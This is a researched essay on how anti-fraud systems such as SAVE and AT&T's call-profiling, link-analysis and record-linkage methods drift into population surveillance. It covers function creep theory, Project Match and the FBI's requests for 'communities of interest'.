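# How anti-fraud analytics become population surveillance

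## What counts as an anti-fraud system, and when has its use drifted?

For 40 years the United States government has run SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements), a data system that agencies use to check whether immigrants qualify for public benefits. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) connected it to Social Security records, which cover most Americans, and encouraged states to upload their entire voter lists to look for registered voters who are not citizens. According to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026), the government's lawyers said that more than 65 million voters in 26 states had been checked by September 2026.

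SAVE is one of many systems that governments, banks and technology firms use to stop people from getting money, benefits or access by deception. These systems need records about many people, most of them honest, and software that can sort them, and both have other uses. A *second use* is any use of a system or its data for a purpose other than the one its owner set it up for. Some second uses amount to *population surveillance*, which means monitoring people in general without first suspecting each of them.

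### Three families of system

*Anti-fraud analytics* is software that uses records of people's behaviour to estimate whether a payment, claim or account is fraudulent. For example, a bank customer who buys groceries in the same two towns every week might pay for a laptop abroad at three in the morning. The bank's software compares the payment with the customer's *behavioural profile*, a running summary of what they normally do, and uses the difference to calculate a *risk score*, which ranks payments by how likely they are to be fraudulent. It then holds the payment and texts the customer to check that it is genuine.

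*Identity verification* has the narrower purpose of checking whether a person is who they say they are. Someone opening an account on a phone photographs a passport, then their own face, and software compares the two pictures. Jisc, the British body that supplies digital services to universities, treats this as a tool with one function. Its *What makes AI creepy* (2020) groups automated face recognition separately, with smart speakers, which are always on and potentially unlimited in purpose. Identity verification and automated face recognition can use much the same software to compare pictures.

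An *eligibility check* establishes whether a person meets the conditions for a benefit or service. The Department of Homeland Security's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2025), the official notice of the changes to SAVE, describes a typical one. An agency enters an applicant's name, date of birth and a number from an identity document. SAVE, which keeps no citizenship register of its own, searches several government databases and returns a status. If the automated search cannot confirm a status, the agency can ask DHS staff to search further, including in paper files. The agency, not SAVE, then decides whether the applicant gets the benefit.

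One organisation may run all three, but they cover different people. An eligibility check normally concerns a person who has just applied for something, and identity verification lasts a few seconds when someone seeks access. Transaction monitoring covers every customer all the time, because the software needs records of normal activity to detect unusual activity. From the day it is switched on, a bank's fraud system therefore monitors customers who are not suspected of anything. It differs from population surveillance because it is used to answer a narrow question and few people see the answer. SAVE differed largely because its checks followed an application, but a state that uploads a voter list is checking people who have not asked a benefits office for anything.

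### Koops's definition of function creep

Critics of such changes usually call them *function creep*. Bert-Jaap Koops, a legal scholar at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, noticed that hundreds of publications a year used the phrase as a criticism but nobody had written a paper on the concept. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable" change in the "proper activity" of a system that processes data.

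A system's "proper activity" is what it is supposed to do. *function creep*, a page from a Utrecht course in digital ethics, explains this with a hammer, which can crush a skull although nobody would call that its proper use. The purpose of a government database is harder to establish than a hammer's, which is common knowledge, because it depends on who wrote it down, how broadly, and who may rewrite it.

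"Imperceptibly" refers to the pace. In an introduction excerpted by The Living Library, Koops lists slowness, invisibility, stealth and uncanniness among the connotations of "creep". Prescription drug monitoring programmes, the US state databases of who receives controlled medicines, are a good example of slow creep. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* traces their history. They began as a healthcare tool for prescribers, gained connections to pharmacy boards across the country, and then opened to police under state laws that expressly allowed it. In many places they now serve as databases for criminal investigation. Legislatures gave police access publicly, so "imperceptible" cannot simply mean secret. A patient may well know of each change and still not notice their combined effect.

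The change is "transformative" because it alters the kind of thing the system does, not merely the amount. Koops argues that such a change is not linear, although it looks like a little more of the same each time. A doctor and a detective can look up the same prescription record, with quite different consequences for the patient.

"Contestable" means that people can reasonably dispute whether the change is acceptable, though readers easily mistake it for "wrong". Koops holds that the pejorative word is useful because it invites that dispute. The parties to the SAVE case disagree even over whether much has changed. In its notice, the Department of Homeland Security wrote that it was "administratively clarifying" the system's purpose, since a 2011 notice had already listed voter registration. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, told the Social Security Administration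 that these were "radical changes" that defied long-established safeguards. Both are partly right, because the 2011 notice did cover voters, but until the overhaul SAVE could confirm the citizenship only of naturalised citizens and some people who had acquired citizenship through their parents. It now also covers people who were citizens at birth.

SAVE also shows a limit of the definition. Two presidential orders in early 2025 called for sharing citizenship data with the states, so the change was hardly stealthy. But states had been checking voters in the enlarged system since May 2025, before the department published its notice on 31 October. Whether that counts as imperceptible is arguable. It is certainly a second use, and that broader term is safer wherever officials changed a system openly.

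### Is reuse the exception?

Koops's definition assumes that a system has a proper activity from which it can depart. Arif Kornweitz rejects this assumption in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, a guest essay for the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. Kornweitz argues that developers build face recognition and similar systems to be repurposed, so function creep is their "modus operandi". In Kornweitz's view, calling each new use an anomaly implies that somebody controlled the system before, and that belief allows further reuse. Kornweitz wants critics to ask who got to define the system's purpose and whom that definition protected.

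The essay's main example is the World Food Programme, the United Nations food-aid agency, which keeps biometric data on aid recipients. When it announced a partnership with Palantir, a US data-analytics company with ties to the intelligence sector, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would think they were supplying data to American agencies. The food agency maintained that Palantir had no access to personal data. Kornweitz argues that the danger was real anyway, because the mere possibility of such use had put people at risk. That is a fair point about harm, but the case is weak evidence that reuse is normal, since no reuse took place.

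Wisman (2013), in *Purpose and Function Creep by Design*, asked whether the European Commission's funding and policy for the Internet of Things, the network of connected everyday devices, built in function creep. This was a hypothesis about a technology that was still emerging, and it predates most of the systems now in dispute.

Kornweitz charges that the usual definitions trace function creep to a system's technical properties. This is not quite fair to Koops, who connects it to policy spillovers and to ratchet effects, where a step once taken is hard to reverse. As Kornweitz reports it, Koops's remedy is for those responsible to assess a system regularly, argue openly that a change fits its purpose, and soften the change where it does not. Koops therefore already expects systems to change. The two disagree over whether the people who run a system can be trusted to conduct the review, and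 Kornweitz doubts it most where police and intelligence agencies can deliberately override limits in the name of security.

One objection is that a good deal of reuse is simply improvement. Koops raised it in an earlier abstract, carried in The Living Library's *The Concept of Function Creep*, asking why authors call the expansion of a system "function creep" rather than "innovation". Driving licences began as a road-safety measure and became the ordinary proof of identity, as *Public health research using cell phone derived mobility data in sub-Saharan Africa* recalls, and few people object. By the same reasoning, researchers who use phone companies' call records to follow an epidemic are also engaged in function creep, and ethical worry usually begins when the new function is less benign than the old one. Kornweitz describes another case, in which a team under Ziad Obermeyer audited an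 algorithm that scored patients' health risks, although the system had not been built for that kind of audit. The team worked out the patients' race, which the algorithm did not use, and found that the algorithm rated Black patients healthier than equally sick white ones because it took the cost of past care as a measure of need.

The objection is right that a change of purpose is not wrong in itself, but a government or company must still show that its own new use is benign. The US government has tried to do this for SAVE. Its lawyers told the Supreme Court that blocking the enlarged system makes ineligible voters harder to detect. Courts and critics can weigh that claim against the harm to citizens whom the system wrongly flags, and it is the kind of argument that "contestable" invites.

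### Three routes to a second use

**Data transfer.** The records stay the same, but someone new gets access to them, as when police gained access to the prescription databases. *Criminal Data Function Creep* (Lageson, 2026) documents records moving in the same way from public bodies to businesses. Courts and police create records to process cases, and companies turn them into background reports and predictive risk scores for landlords and employers. Lageson interviewed people in New Jersey and compared the public and private records of 104 residents. Some of the data were wrong, some were misleading, and some were impossible for the person concerned to find out about. Many people gave up trying to correct them. Errors are passed on with the records, and the new user may have no way to notice them.

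In **method transfer**, a company or agency takes software, or only a technique, that works on fraud and applies it to a different problem. No personal records need to change hands. *The irresistible temptation for algorithmic function creep* (Carrigan, 2015) reproduces a passage in which the media scholar Mark Andrejevic quotes the data-mining specialist Colleen McCue as saying that the tools used to measure credit risk, discover fraud and identify customers about to change phone company can also be used against terrorism. The statistical change is very small, since in each case the software learns what known examples have in common and ranks everyone else by resemblance to them. However, the software's ability to rank people as possible terrorists does not establish that it finds any terrorists.

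Philosophers of technology distinguish between a tool's core technical operation, what it lets its users do, and the role it comes to play in society. In an anti-fraud system, the operation is scoring how unusual something is, and users may act on the score by stopping a card payment or selecting a traveller for questioning. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) applies these distinctions to the European Union's AI Act and concludes that specifying an AI system's technical operation is necessary but not sufficient for regulating it.

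An anti-fraud system's use can drift when officials change what they look for, even if the institution, data and software stay the same. In *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, Dedyaev (2026) argues that the term "function creep" misses this shift because it describes a system that does more than before, whereas a welfare agency can keep its mandate and move from helping claimants towards policing them. Dedyaev's indicator of the shift is whether the claimant, rather than the state, bears the consequences of a false alarm.

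Dedyaev also explains why the tilt tends to go one way. An agency can count violations detected and money saved within a single budget cycle, but it can hardly count the crises its help prevented. MiDAS, Michigan's system for detecting fraud in unemployment benefits, falsely accused tens of thousands of people. One administrative decision switched it on, but reversing it took nine years and a $20 million settlement. Dedyaev based the argument on six state and county systems, chosen to trace a mechanism and not to represent the field, and so gives no estimate of how common the drift is. Changes of target are probably also the hardest to document, because no contract or data-sharing agreement has to record them.

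A single case can combine routes. DHS transferred Social Security records into SAVE and then extended the system's screening beyond applicants to voters.

### Five questions for each case

Because the word "creep" carries a verdict, it helps to establish the facts of a case first:

1. What was the original purpose?
2. What is the new use?
3. Who decided on it?
4. On what legal basis?
5. Does the evidence consist of a court finding, an official document, reporting or an allegation?

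*Judicial review of algorithmic administrative systems* (Ameen, Towfiq and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for judges who review "smart city" systems. The judge identifies the system's original purpose and legal basis, then asks whether the new purpose is materially different and has explicit authority. The test also covers limits on sharing and retention, risks to particular groups, and independent oversight. The paper bases the test on a synthesis of legal doctrine and does not try it on real cases. The test also assumes a court that can demand the documents. Outside court, it is often unclear who made the decision and how good the evidence is.

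The original purpose can be unclear even when it is written down. The Department of Homeland Security's list of uses for SAVE ends with "any other purpose authorized by law", which is so broad that almost no lawful use could count as a departure. Describing the new use also takes care, because a use that somebody fears is different from one that has happened. The decision to adopt it may come from a legislature, a minister, a software supplier or an analyst with access to the data, and each answers to somebody different. The legal basis is a separate matter. In European law it depends on *purpose limitation*, the principle that data collected for one purpose may not be used for an incompatible one. A reuse can have a sound legal basis and still be objectionable, as many doctors and patients consider police searches of prescription records to be.

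The quality of the evidence varies most of all. *Short- and Long-Term Predicted and Witnessed Consequences of Digital Surveillance*, a review of writing on the Covid-19 pandemic, found 30 works that raised the danger of creep, but most of the discussion was speculation based on earlier emergencies, such as the aftermath of the attacks of 11 September 2001. An official notice is good evidence of what an agency has authorised itself to do, but poor evidence of how well the system works. A campaign group's description is an allegation until other evidence supports it, though campaigners are often the first to notice a change. Even a court finding can be provisional. In June 2026 a federal judge held that the enlarged SAVE broke three federal statutes and blocked it, but in September, NPR reported, the Supreme Court allowed it to run again for the time being, with three justices dissenting.

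## How do anti-fraud systems learn what a person normally does?

Telephone companies had records of ordinary behaviour early because they logged every call for billing, and fraud gave them a strong reason to use those records. Thieves broke into office switchboards or signed up for service under false names, then sold international calls cheaply. Customers who read their bills noticed the strange charges, but because bills came monthly, thieves could go unnoticed for several weeks. Researchers at the US telephone company AT&T and at Bell Labs, the laboratory of the equipment maker Lucent, published the methods they devised in response. Few fraud teams do this, because publishing a method helps criminals evade it.

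### Fixed thresholds

The simplest method is a limit that applies to everyone. *Fraud Detection in Telecommunications* (Becker, Volinsky and Wilks, 2009), a history of AT&T's systems, gives the example of an alert for any phone that makes more than a set number of calls to one country within an hour, if the calls average more than a set length. Such a rule is quick to write and easy to understand.

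A thief can find a phone company's usage limit by experiment. He keeps his calls short at first, lengthens them when nobody intervenes, and notes how much he was using when the company cut him off. From then on he stays just below that level. *Detecting Fraud in the Real World*, a Bell Labs paper by Cahill, Lambert and colleagues, adds that experienced fraudsters expect such limits and keep their activity low on any one account.

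Honest customers also set off the alarm often, because a limit low enough to protect a corner shop will flag a large firm on most working days. AT&T responded by setting separate limits for each hour of the day, day of the week and country called, and one of its early systems had about 30,000 of them. Staff struggled to maintain so many, and the limits were still not tailored to individual customers. Detection was also slow. When software adds up calls only once an hour, a fraud runs for half an hour on average before anyone can notice it.

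A partial remedy was to give each account its own limits. Cahill and colleagues describe a 1997 method by Fawcett and Provost in which an international call might count as "long" if it lasted more than three standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely values vary) above that account's average. However, the method needed at least 30 days of honest calls to learn from, and a person who opens an account intending never to pay doesn't provide any.

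### Personal profiles

In 1995 researchers at AT&T began to replace limits with a "signature", a behavioural profile of each phone number. Each signature took up about 500 bytes, roughly the length of a short paragraph, and summarised how often the phone made calls, at what hours, for how long, and which countries and numbers it called most.

The central operation is an update that blends the past with the present:

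new profile = λ × old profile + (1 − λ) × today's activity

The number λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the past counts. Suppose a customer usually makes 20 minutes of international calls a day, λ is 0.9, and one day the total is 120 minutes. The new profile is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 120, or 30 minutes. If the next day's total is 20 minutes, the profile falls to 29. Each day's weight shrinks by a tenth every day afterwards, so about 4% of it remains after a month. The software can update the profile using only its current value and the new day's total, without the old call records.

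The software decides whether to raise an alert by comparing the day's 120 minutes with the customer's previous average of 20, before updating that average. Whether a gap of 100 minutes matters depends on how much the customer's usage normally varies. If the standard deviation is 15 minutes and the company sets its alarm at three standard deviations, anything above 65 minutes triggers an alert, including this customer's 120. A travel agent might also average 20 minutes but have a standard deviation of 50, because most days are quiet and a few are very busy. The agent's threshold would be 170 minutes, so 120 would not trigger an alert.

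The formula has a weakness that a thief could exploit without knowing it. If he makes 120 minutes of calls every day and the software absorbs each day into the profile, the profile climbs from 20 minutes to 30, then 39, then 47. On the ninth day it stands at 77, only 43 minutes below the thief's usage, and the alarm doesn't go off because the software now treats his calls as the customer's normal behavior.

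Cahill and colleagues deal with this by scoring each call before the profile can learn from it. Their software keeps a second profile, built from the calls of known fraudsters, and asks which of the two the call fits better:

call score = log (probability of such a call under the fraud profile ÷ probability under the customer's profile)

Suppose that hour-long calls to a certain country make up 20% of known fraudulent calls and 1% of this customer's calls. The ratio is 20, and the score is its natural logarithm, about 3, which is suspicious. For a customer who makes 40% of their calls to that country at that length, the ratio is one half and the score is about −0.7. The software updates the customer's profile with calls that have negative scores and leaves out calls with high scores. For scores in between, it decides partly at random, and it is less likely to include a call with a higher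 score. AT&T's version keeps a running total of suspicion for each phone number and reduces it every day unless new signs of fraud appear.

Any profile that adapts to honest changes, such as a new job or a relative moving abroad, will also adapt to a thief who raises his usage gradually.

A new customer has no history, so the software starts with a profile built from other customers. AT&T's system chose this profile from an existing stock, based on the number's first two calls. Because the software compares the account with those of honest customers, it can flag an account on which every call is fraudulent. The "personal" profile therefore begins as a guess about what kind of person has just signed up.

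These profiles are small enough for a company to keep one for every customer. Cahill and colleagues reduced 33 gigabytes of one mobile network's call records, covering about 1.5 million customers, to 300 megabytes of profiles, which fitted in a computer's main memory. A fraud system can therefore check each new call as it happens against a profile of the customer's past calls.

### Link analysis

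Statistics about hours and minutes reveal little about a person's relationships. Link analysis adds this information by scoring an account on its connections to others. *Communities of Interest* (Cortes, Pregibon and Volinsky, 2001) describes how AT&T did this for its long-distance network. Each phone number was a point, and a line joined any two numbers in contact, weighted by the number or total length of their calls. The network had hundreds of millions of points and gained hundreds of millions of lines every day, too many to analyse whole.

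The software stored a small set of contacts for each number, called its "community of interest". It kept the nine strongest contacts that the number called and the nine strongest that called it, and grouped the rest into one category called "other". Most residential accounts had no more than nine such contacts. Dropping the weak ones also removed noise, since a few per cent of all calls are misdialled.

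Every night the software updated each neighbourhood with the formula above, setting λ to 0.85 so that each one reflected roughly the past month. In a worked example from Becker and colleagues, a contact with an existing weight of 5.0 and a new-day weight of 6.2 moves to 0.85 × 5.0 + 0.15 × 6.2, or 5.2. A number that appears for the first time with a weight of 10.0 enters the list at 1.5 and replaces an old contact whose weight had faded to 0.2.

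The choice of λ decides how long an old relationship counts. In *Building an Effective Representation for Dynamic Networks*, Hill, Agarwal and colleagues (2005) calculated that a one-hour call fades to almost nothing in a few weeks if λ is 0.75, several months if it is 0.95, and nearly two years if it is 0.99. They chose the value by testing how well a phone number's past contacts predicted its future ones, and found that discarding weak and stale links usually improved the prediction. A company can therefore discard much of the detail in its customers' calls and still predict whom they will call next.

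Once it had mapped these neighbourhoods, AT&T could look for what Cortes and colleagues called "guilt by association". One week after a new account opened, the software collected its contacts, marked those that security staff had already identified as fraudulent, and ranked the new accounts by how much fraud surrounded them. In one case, five numbers around a new account had recently been disconnected for fraud.

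Cortes and colleagues tested the idea in two ways. They first measured distance, counting direct contact between two numbers as one step and contact through a third number as two. A reader of *AT&T Explains Guilt by Association*, a post on the Princeton technology policy blog Freedom to Tinker, summarised the resulting chart as showing that 60% of fraudulent accounts were within one or two steps of another fraudulent account, while more than 60% of legitimate accounts were four or more steps from any fraudulent account. These percentages are approximate because they were read from the height of the bars. Honest accounts so outnumber fraudulent ones that most of the accounts close to a fraudster may still be honest.

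In the second test, AT&T's network security staff investigated 105 cases. The more fraudulent numbers a new account had in its neighbourhood, the more likely the investigators were to confirm fraud, though the relationship was noisy. This is good evidence that the ranking put cases in a useful order. The test could not measure how many fraudsters were missed because they had no known fraudster among their contacts.

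*Graph-based Anomaly Detection and Description* (2014), a survey that counts AT&T's work among the earliest of its kind, explains that fraudulent accounts are closely linked because their owners either call each other or call the same numbers. Becker and colleagues describe owners of adult chat lines who would pose as a flower shop or a sweet shop, obtain a toll-free number, perhaps with a stolen credit card, and leave the bill unpaid. AT&T shut the number down but had only false details for the owner, who then opened another. So the company watched the callers, and when the same people began to call a new toll-free number, it had probably found the next chat line. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that these callers "were not necessarily fraudulent themselves".

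Fraudsters can adapt to link analysis, as they did to thresholds. *Graph-Based Fraud Detection in the Face of Camouflage* describes sellers of fake reviews and followers who also link their accounts to famous singers or well-liked products to look normal. Earlier algorithms searched for unusually dense clusters of links without allowing for this disguise. But a fraudster who sells thousands of links still has to create them, and cannot avoid forming a cluster.

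### Record linkage

A customer whom AT&T had cut off for not paying could return under another name, and sometimes rearranging a few letters was enough to get past the sales staff. Record linkage means deciding whether two records or accounts belong to the same person. Ordinary methods compare names, addresses and dates of birth, so they fail if the person has stolen someone else's details.

Cortes and colleagues compared accounts by their calls, reasoning that someone who takes a new name still rings the same friends and relatives. Their software stored the calling networks of about 1,000 accounts recently closed for fraud and compared every new account with each of them. With tens of thousands of new accounts a day, it made tens of millions of comparisons daily.

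Each comparison measures how much two accounts' contact lists overlap. One measure, the Dice coefficient, is in its simplest form twice the number of shared contacts divided by the combined length of the two lists. Two accounts with nine contacts each, six of them shared, score 12 ÷ 18, or about 0.67. But shared contacts mean little if they are all airlines and customer-service lines that many people call. The software therefore also considered how rare each shared contact was. The most informative was a number that only those two accounts called.

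AT&T used the method in its Repetitive Debtors Database. Each day the fraud team received a ranked list of likely matches, phoned the customers and made further checks. By evening the researchers had the results and could adjust the software. Becker and colleagues write that the method "drastically improved the amount of fraud detected", but give no figure.

A set of contacts, called a "communications fingerprint", describes the person behind a phone number rather than the number. It persists when the person changes their number, name or address. That is useful against a habitual debtor, and it would work equally well on someone who had changed numbers to escape a violent partner.

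### Devices and behavioural biometrics

When people use the internet or a smartphone, their device provides another kind of link. A *device fingerprint* is a set of technical details, such as the model, software version and settings, that together distinguish one phone or computer from others. A mobile phone also has an IMEI, a serial number that identifies the handset.

*Uncovering Insurance Fraud Conspiracy with Network Learning* (2020) compares networks that connect an online service's customers by payments, friendships or shared devices. High-risk accounts tended to use the same group of devices, and fraudulent accounts lay close together in the device network. The payment network did not separate fraudulent accounts from regular customers in this way.

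*Connecting The Dots To Combat Collective Fraud* (2021) applies similar reasoning to bonuses for inviting new users. Natural invitations branch irregularly because some people invite several friends and others invite none. A fraudster with ten accounts has each one invite the next, forming a long chain, to use every account as fully as possible. The paper proposes two further signs: the average number of accounts registered on each handset in a group, and the share of accounts that pass their bonus to someone else. Neither proves fraud, since a family with one phone will also have several accounts on it. But many accounts on one handset with a single beneficiary are hard to explain innocently.

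A device alone cannot show who is holding it, so *behavioural biometrics* attempt to identify the person by measuring how they physically use it. When somebody types, software can record how long they hold down each key and how long they take to reach the next one. When they swipe, it can record the speed, length and curve of the movement. Motion sensors register the angle at which they hold the phone and how much it shakes.

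The procedure is then much the same as for calls. The software builds a profile over many sessions and compares each new session with it. If a customer normally holds a key down for 90 milliseconds and somebody logs in with the correct password but holds each key for 140, the bank may ask for further proof of identity. An intruder who knows the password would still find it hard to imitate the owner's typing. The owner's typing can also change because of injury, illness or a new phone, so a difference is only one sign among several. The software keeps measuring after login, usually without the customer noticing, and a record of tremor or slowing fingers may contain information about their health.

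### Risk scores from many signals

A modern system may produce dozens of such signals for a single payment or call, and somebody has to decide which cases to examine first. A *supervised model* is software that learns from past cases that people have already labeled with the right answer. Given thousands of payments that investigators marked as fraud or not fraud, it calculates how much weight to give each signal and combines them into one risk score.

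A US patent, *Self-learning real-time prioritization of telecommunication fraud control actions*, describes a model that uses the current alert, the facts of the case and other risk factors to calculate how likely a call is to be fraudulent. Analysts work through a queue with the likeliest frauds first, and their verdicts go back into the model to improve later predictions. But analysts can give verdicts only on cases they open, and they are likely to open the ones the model ranks highest. If the model ranks a type of fraud low, it may therefore get too little evidence to correct that ranking.

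More recent models learn from both behaviour and links between accounts. In the insurance study, the software assigns each account measures of its online behaviour, then uses a *graph neural network*, a model that combines an account's measures with those of the accounts connected to it. A customer's score can therefore rise because of what other people do.

Becker and colleagues were sceptical of large models. They found that many small detectors, each for one kind of fraud, did as well as more elaborate techniques, and that some of the best were plain lists of known bad numbers. Instead of giving analysts a single score for a case's importance, they preferred to supply the facts and let analysts weigh the money at stake, the work involved and the chance of a false alarm, as experienced investigators do. Their experience predates today's machine learning, so it does not show which approach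 now detects more fraud. But a list of reasons is easier for an analyst to check, and for a customer to dispute, than a single score.

### The database and the people

The algorithms were a small part of the system. Becker and colleagues list five components: a continuous supply of call records, a database to hold them, the detection algorithms, people who verify fraud and act on it, and visual tools that help those people see patterns.

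AT&T collected information on billions of calls a day, mostly from the records it used to prepare bills. The fraud system was therefore a second use of billing data, though one few customers would object to. The company kept the details of every call for several years, and a 2005 survey of the world's largest databases ranked its collection first. An analyst could retrieve a phone number's latest 2,000 international calls in under a minute.

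Once such a database exists, Becker and colleagues write, it "fills many needs beyond providing information for the fraud system". The needs they mention are modest: studying past frauds, testing new algorithms on old calls, and seeing how a customer's habits have developed. They do not discuss policing. But AT&T did not need to keep years of calls just to maintain profiles, and anyone with access to the full records can use them to answer questions that nobody had in mind when the company stored them.

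*AT&T Invents Programming Language for Mass Surveillance* (Singel, 2007) reported that AT&T had built the system in the late 1990s to find marketing leads as well as returning fraudsters, and that the FBI had since requested communities of interest from phone companies. Route Fifty's *AT&T language tracks phone usage* (2007), which summarises the same reporting, notes that Hancock, the programming language AT&T wrote for this work, could also follow mobile phone users from town to town.

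The system had to be easy to extend because fraud constantly changes. A program read calls one by one and passed each to independent modules. Each module looked for a particular pattern, and the design did not limit these patterns to fraud. Adding a module took the researchers as little as 45 minutes, including tests.

Human reviewers were the main check on mistakes. The same calls might be theft on one account and ordinary business on another. Becker and colleagues thought people were far better than software at recognising a legitimate change in calling, so they treated alerts as clues to investigate. An analyst who suspected that someone had broken into a firm's switchboard would look at the calls, ring the firm, and offer to block the traffic until the switchboard was secure.

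### Why the methods transfer

A profile identifies behaviour that is unusual for a person, link analysis identifies connected accounts, and record linkage identifies accounts that probably belong to the same person. None of these methods detects fraud itself. The fraud label comes from a separate input, which an operator can replace without changing the rest of the system.

Fraud enters the call score's formula only through the profile of known fraudulent calls, and a profile of any other group's calls could take its place. Cahill and colleagues note that the designer may also use a neutral profile, in which all kinds of call are equally likely. The score then measures only how unexpected a call is for the customer, whatever the reason. In guilt by association, the replaceable input is the list of numbers security staff have marked. In the debtors' database, it is the set of 1,000 closed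 accounts, and in a supervised model, it is the investigators' verdicts.

The researchers saw the breadth of their methods as a merit. Cahill and colleagues suggested using profiles to find website visitors who were about to buy something. Hill and colleagues tried their version on calls, web logs and email, and considered it suitable for any field with transaction records. AT&T itself used profiles to work out whether a phone number belonged to a home or a business. *Telecom Social Network Analysis Driven Fraud Prediction And Credit Scoring* (Howe, 2014), a Mastercard patent application, proposes building a network of people from their call records and using it both to predict fraud and to judge their credit. Under this proposal, a person's friends might affect whether that person can borrow, through the same technique that detected chat lines.

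Criminal investigators ask similar questions about this kind of data. *Forensic Analysis of Phone Call Networks* (2013) presents LogAnalysis, a program that draws the call network of people suspected of belonging to criminal organisations. When an investigator clicks on one person, the program highlights everyone connected to that person and those who share the most contacts with them. Contact with a suspect is not evidence of a crime, and the investigator has to work out what the link means, as AT&T's security staff did.

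The software does not come with a way to correct its mistakes. An AT&T analyst could phone the customer and often settle the matter in one conversation. Millions of customers also read their bills every month, and their complaints gave the company a rough idea of how much fraud it had missed. A person whom LogAnalysis highlights gets no bill listing the connection and may never learn there was anything to dispute.

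## Which early fraud tools were taken up by police and intelligence agencies?

The US government's first major computer search for fraud, Project Match, relied on *data matching*, which means comparing two sets of records to find people who appear in both or whose details conflict. It searched payroll records for signs of fraud, without using profiles or link analysis. The FBI and drug agents later adopted call analysis that AT&T had used for fraud control.

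### Project Match

In 1977 Joseph Califano, who ran the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), set out to find federal employees who were drawing welfare illegally. HEW compared the federal payroll, held by the Civil Service Commission, with the rolls of Aid to Families with Dependent Children, a cash benefit for poor families. In *Project Match*, the commission's executive director, Jacobson (1977), told personnel directors that the aim was to "put our own house in order" and to encourage state and local governments to do the same. The first comparison, in the District of Columbia, produced more than 1,700 names. Jacobson warned that many of them would prove to be entitled to their benefits, and that agencies must not reveal a name or act on it before a full review.

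Time magazine reported that the wider comparison covered 1.8 million employees and had so far found 26,334 names on both lists, about 1.5% of the payroll. A pilot among HEW's 6,000 employees in Washington suggested that such hits were worth pursuing. Of 216 people on both lists, 77 were ineligible and another 39 were receiving too much, so more than half of the hits revealed a wrong payment. But someone had to check each case by hand. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, later wrote that by March 1978 the project had identified 7,100 employees who might be ineligible and had produced more information than officials could follow up.

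The main objection was legal. The Privacy Act of 1974 let an agency pass on a record without the person's consent for a "routine use", meaning one compatible with the purpose for which the agency had collected the record. The Civil Service Commission's general counsel pointed out that the government had not collected payroll data "with a view toward detecting welfare abuses". The counsel also objected that nothing about any particular employee made a violation probable at that stage. This second objection applies to every later system in this section, because investigators normally request records about someone they already suspect, whereas matching searches everybody's records to find suspects. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other critics called this a "fishing expedition".

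The project went ahead despite these objections. The Commission released its tapes, arguing that HEW could have demanded the data under the Freedom of Information Act anyway. The Defense Department, which had also held back, declared the match a new routine use. OTA lists ten kinds of transfer the project required, from the first payroll tapes to the referral of suspects for prosecution, and officials found a justification for each. The Justice Department advised against notifying employees because it regarded Project Match as "a law enforcement program". Opponents replied that this hardly fitted the claim that the match was a routine use of personnel files. The White House budget office conceded in a letter to a congressman that compatibility was "ultimately largely a matter of judgment".

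The officials did have a real problem. Congress's auditors estimated that welfare agencies had paid out about $867 million in error in 1978–79 because recipients misreported their income and assets. The officials also had public support. In a 1979 survey, 87% thought the government was justified in checking welfare rolls against employment records.

From 1979, Congress required states to match welfare rolls against wage records, and the number of federal matches nearly tripled between 1980 and 1984. Some of the new matches had little to do with fraud. One law, for example, used eligibility checks for federal student aid to enforce military draft registration, directing the education department to find ways of verifying that recipients had registered.

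The errors spread as well. In 1982 Massachusetts compared its welfare recipients with bank records, flagged about 600 people as having too much money in the bank, and sent termination notices to about 160 of them. More than 110 of those cases rested on mistaken information, such as a wrong social security number, or on money held in trust for a burial. In 1984 Congress barred agencies from cutting benefits until they had independently verified the information. A 1988 law put matching programmes under closer oversight, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection*.

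### The FBI's requests for "communities of interest"

Lichtblau (2007), in *F.B.I. Data Mining Reached Beyond Initial Targets*, reported that the FBI had asked phone companies for the "community of interest" of people under suspicion. AT&T's researchers had used the same term for this kind of call analysis in their 2001 paper on fraud. The requests came in national security letters, secret demands for records that the FBI can issue without a judge's approval. In August 2005, for instance, the bureau sent a list of suspect phone numbers and asked for a community of interest for each. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that had sued for the documents, found nearly identical wording a dozen times in records from one six-month period.

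Officials and people in the industry told Lichtblau that such a request might show whom a target called most, how long and at what hours they talked, which regions the target called, and any sudden change in activity. AT&T's fraud profiles recorded much the same things. But the FBI wanted to know who else might be involved in terrorism, so it obtained details of people against whom it had no evidence except a phone call.

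The record supports the transfer of a method from fraud detection to the FBI, but leaves open whether the FBI's answers came from the fraud team's own programs. Matt Blaze, a computer scientist who had worked for AT&T and advised the FBI, told Lichtblau that phone companies could easily supply the analysis because they already did it for marketing, network planning and fraud detection. Andrew Appel, writing on Freedom to Tinker, connected the requests directly to AT&T's 2001 paper. Blaze mentioned Analyst's Notebook, a program for charting links, as an example of the software the companies used. Route Fifty judged the evidence of any tie between the FBI and Hancock, AT&T's own programming language, to be "dubious".

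The data the FBI could get from a phone company depended heavily on what the company had already built. Verizon told Congress in a letter that the FBI had asked for everyone a customer called and everyone those people called, but that it did not keep this "two-generation community of interest" (Nakashima, 2007, *Verizon Says It Turned Over Data Without Court Orders*). Verizon did give federal authorities other data. According to CRN's *Verizon Disclosures Raise Renewed Questions On Phone Records, Privacy*, it had done so 720 times on an emergency basis since January 2005, and 94,000 times under a subpoena or court order. The FBI could still have assembled a network from individual records, but it would have had to do the work itself, one request at a time.

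AT&T also wrote to Congress but gave no details of what it had handed over. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Telecommunications Companies Respond to Committee Inquiry into NSA Wiretapping Program Participation* (2007) records that the committee's chairman blamed the administration for preventing the companies from defending themselves. The committee also asked privacy groups how likely it was that government databases of personal information would be used for other purposes.

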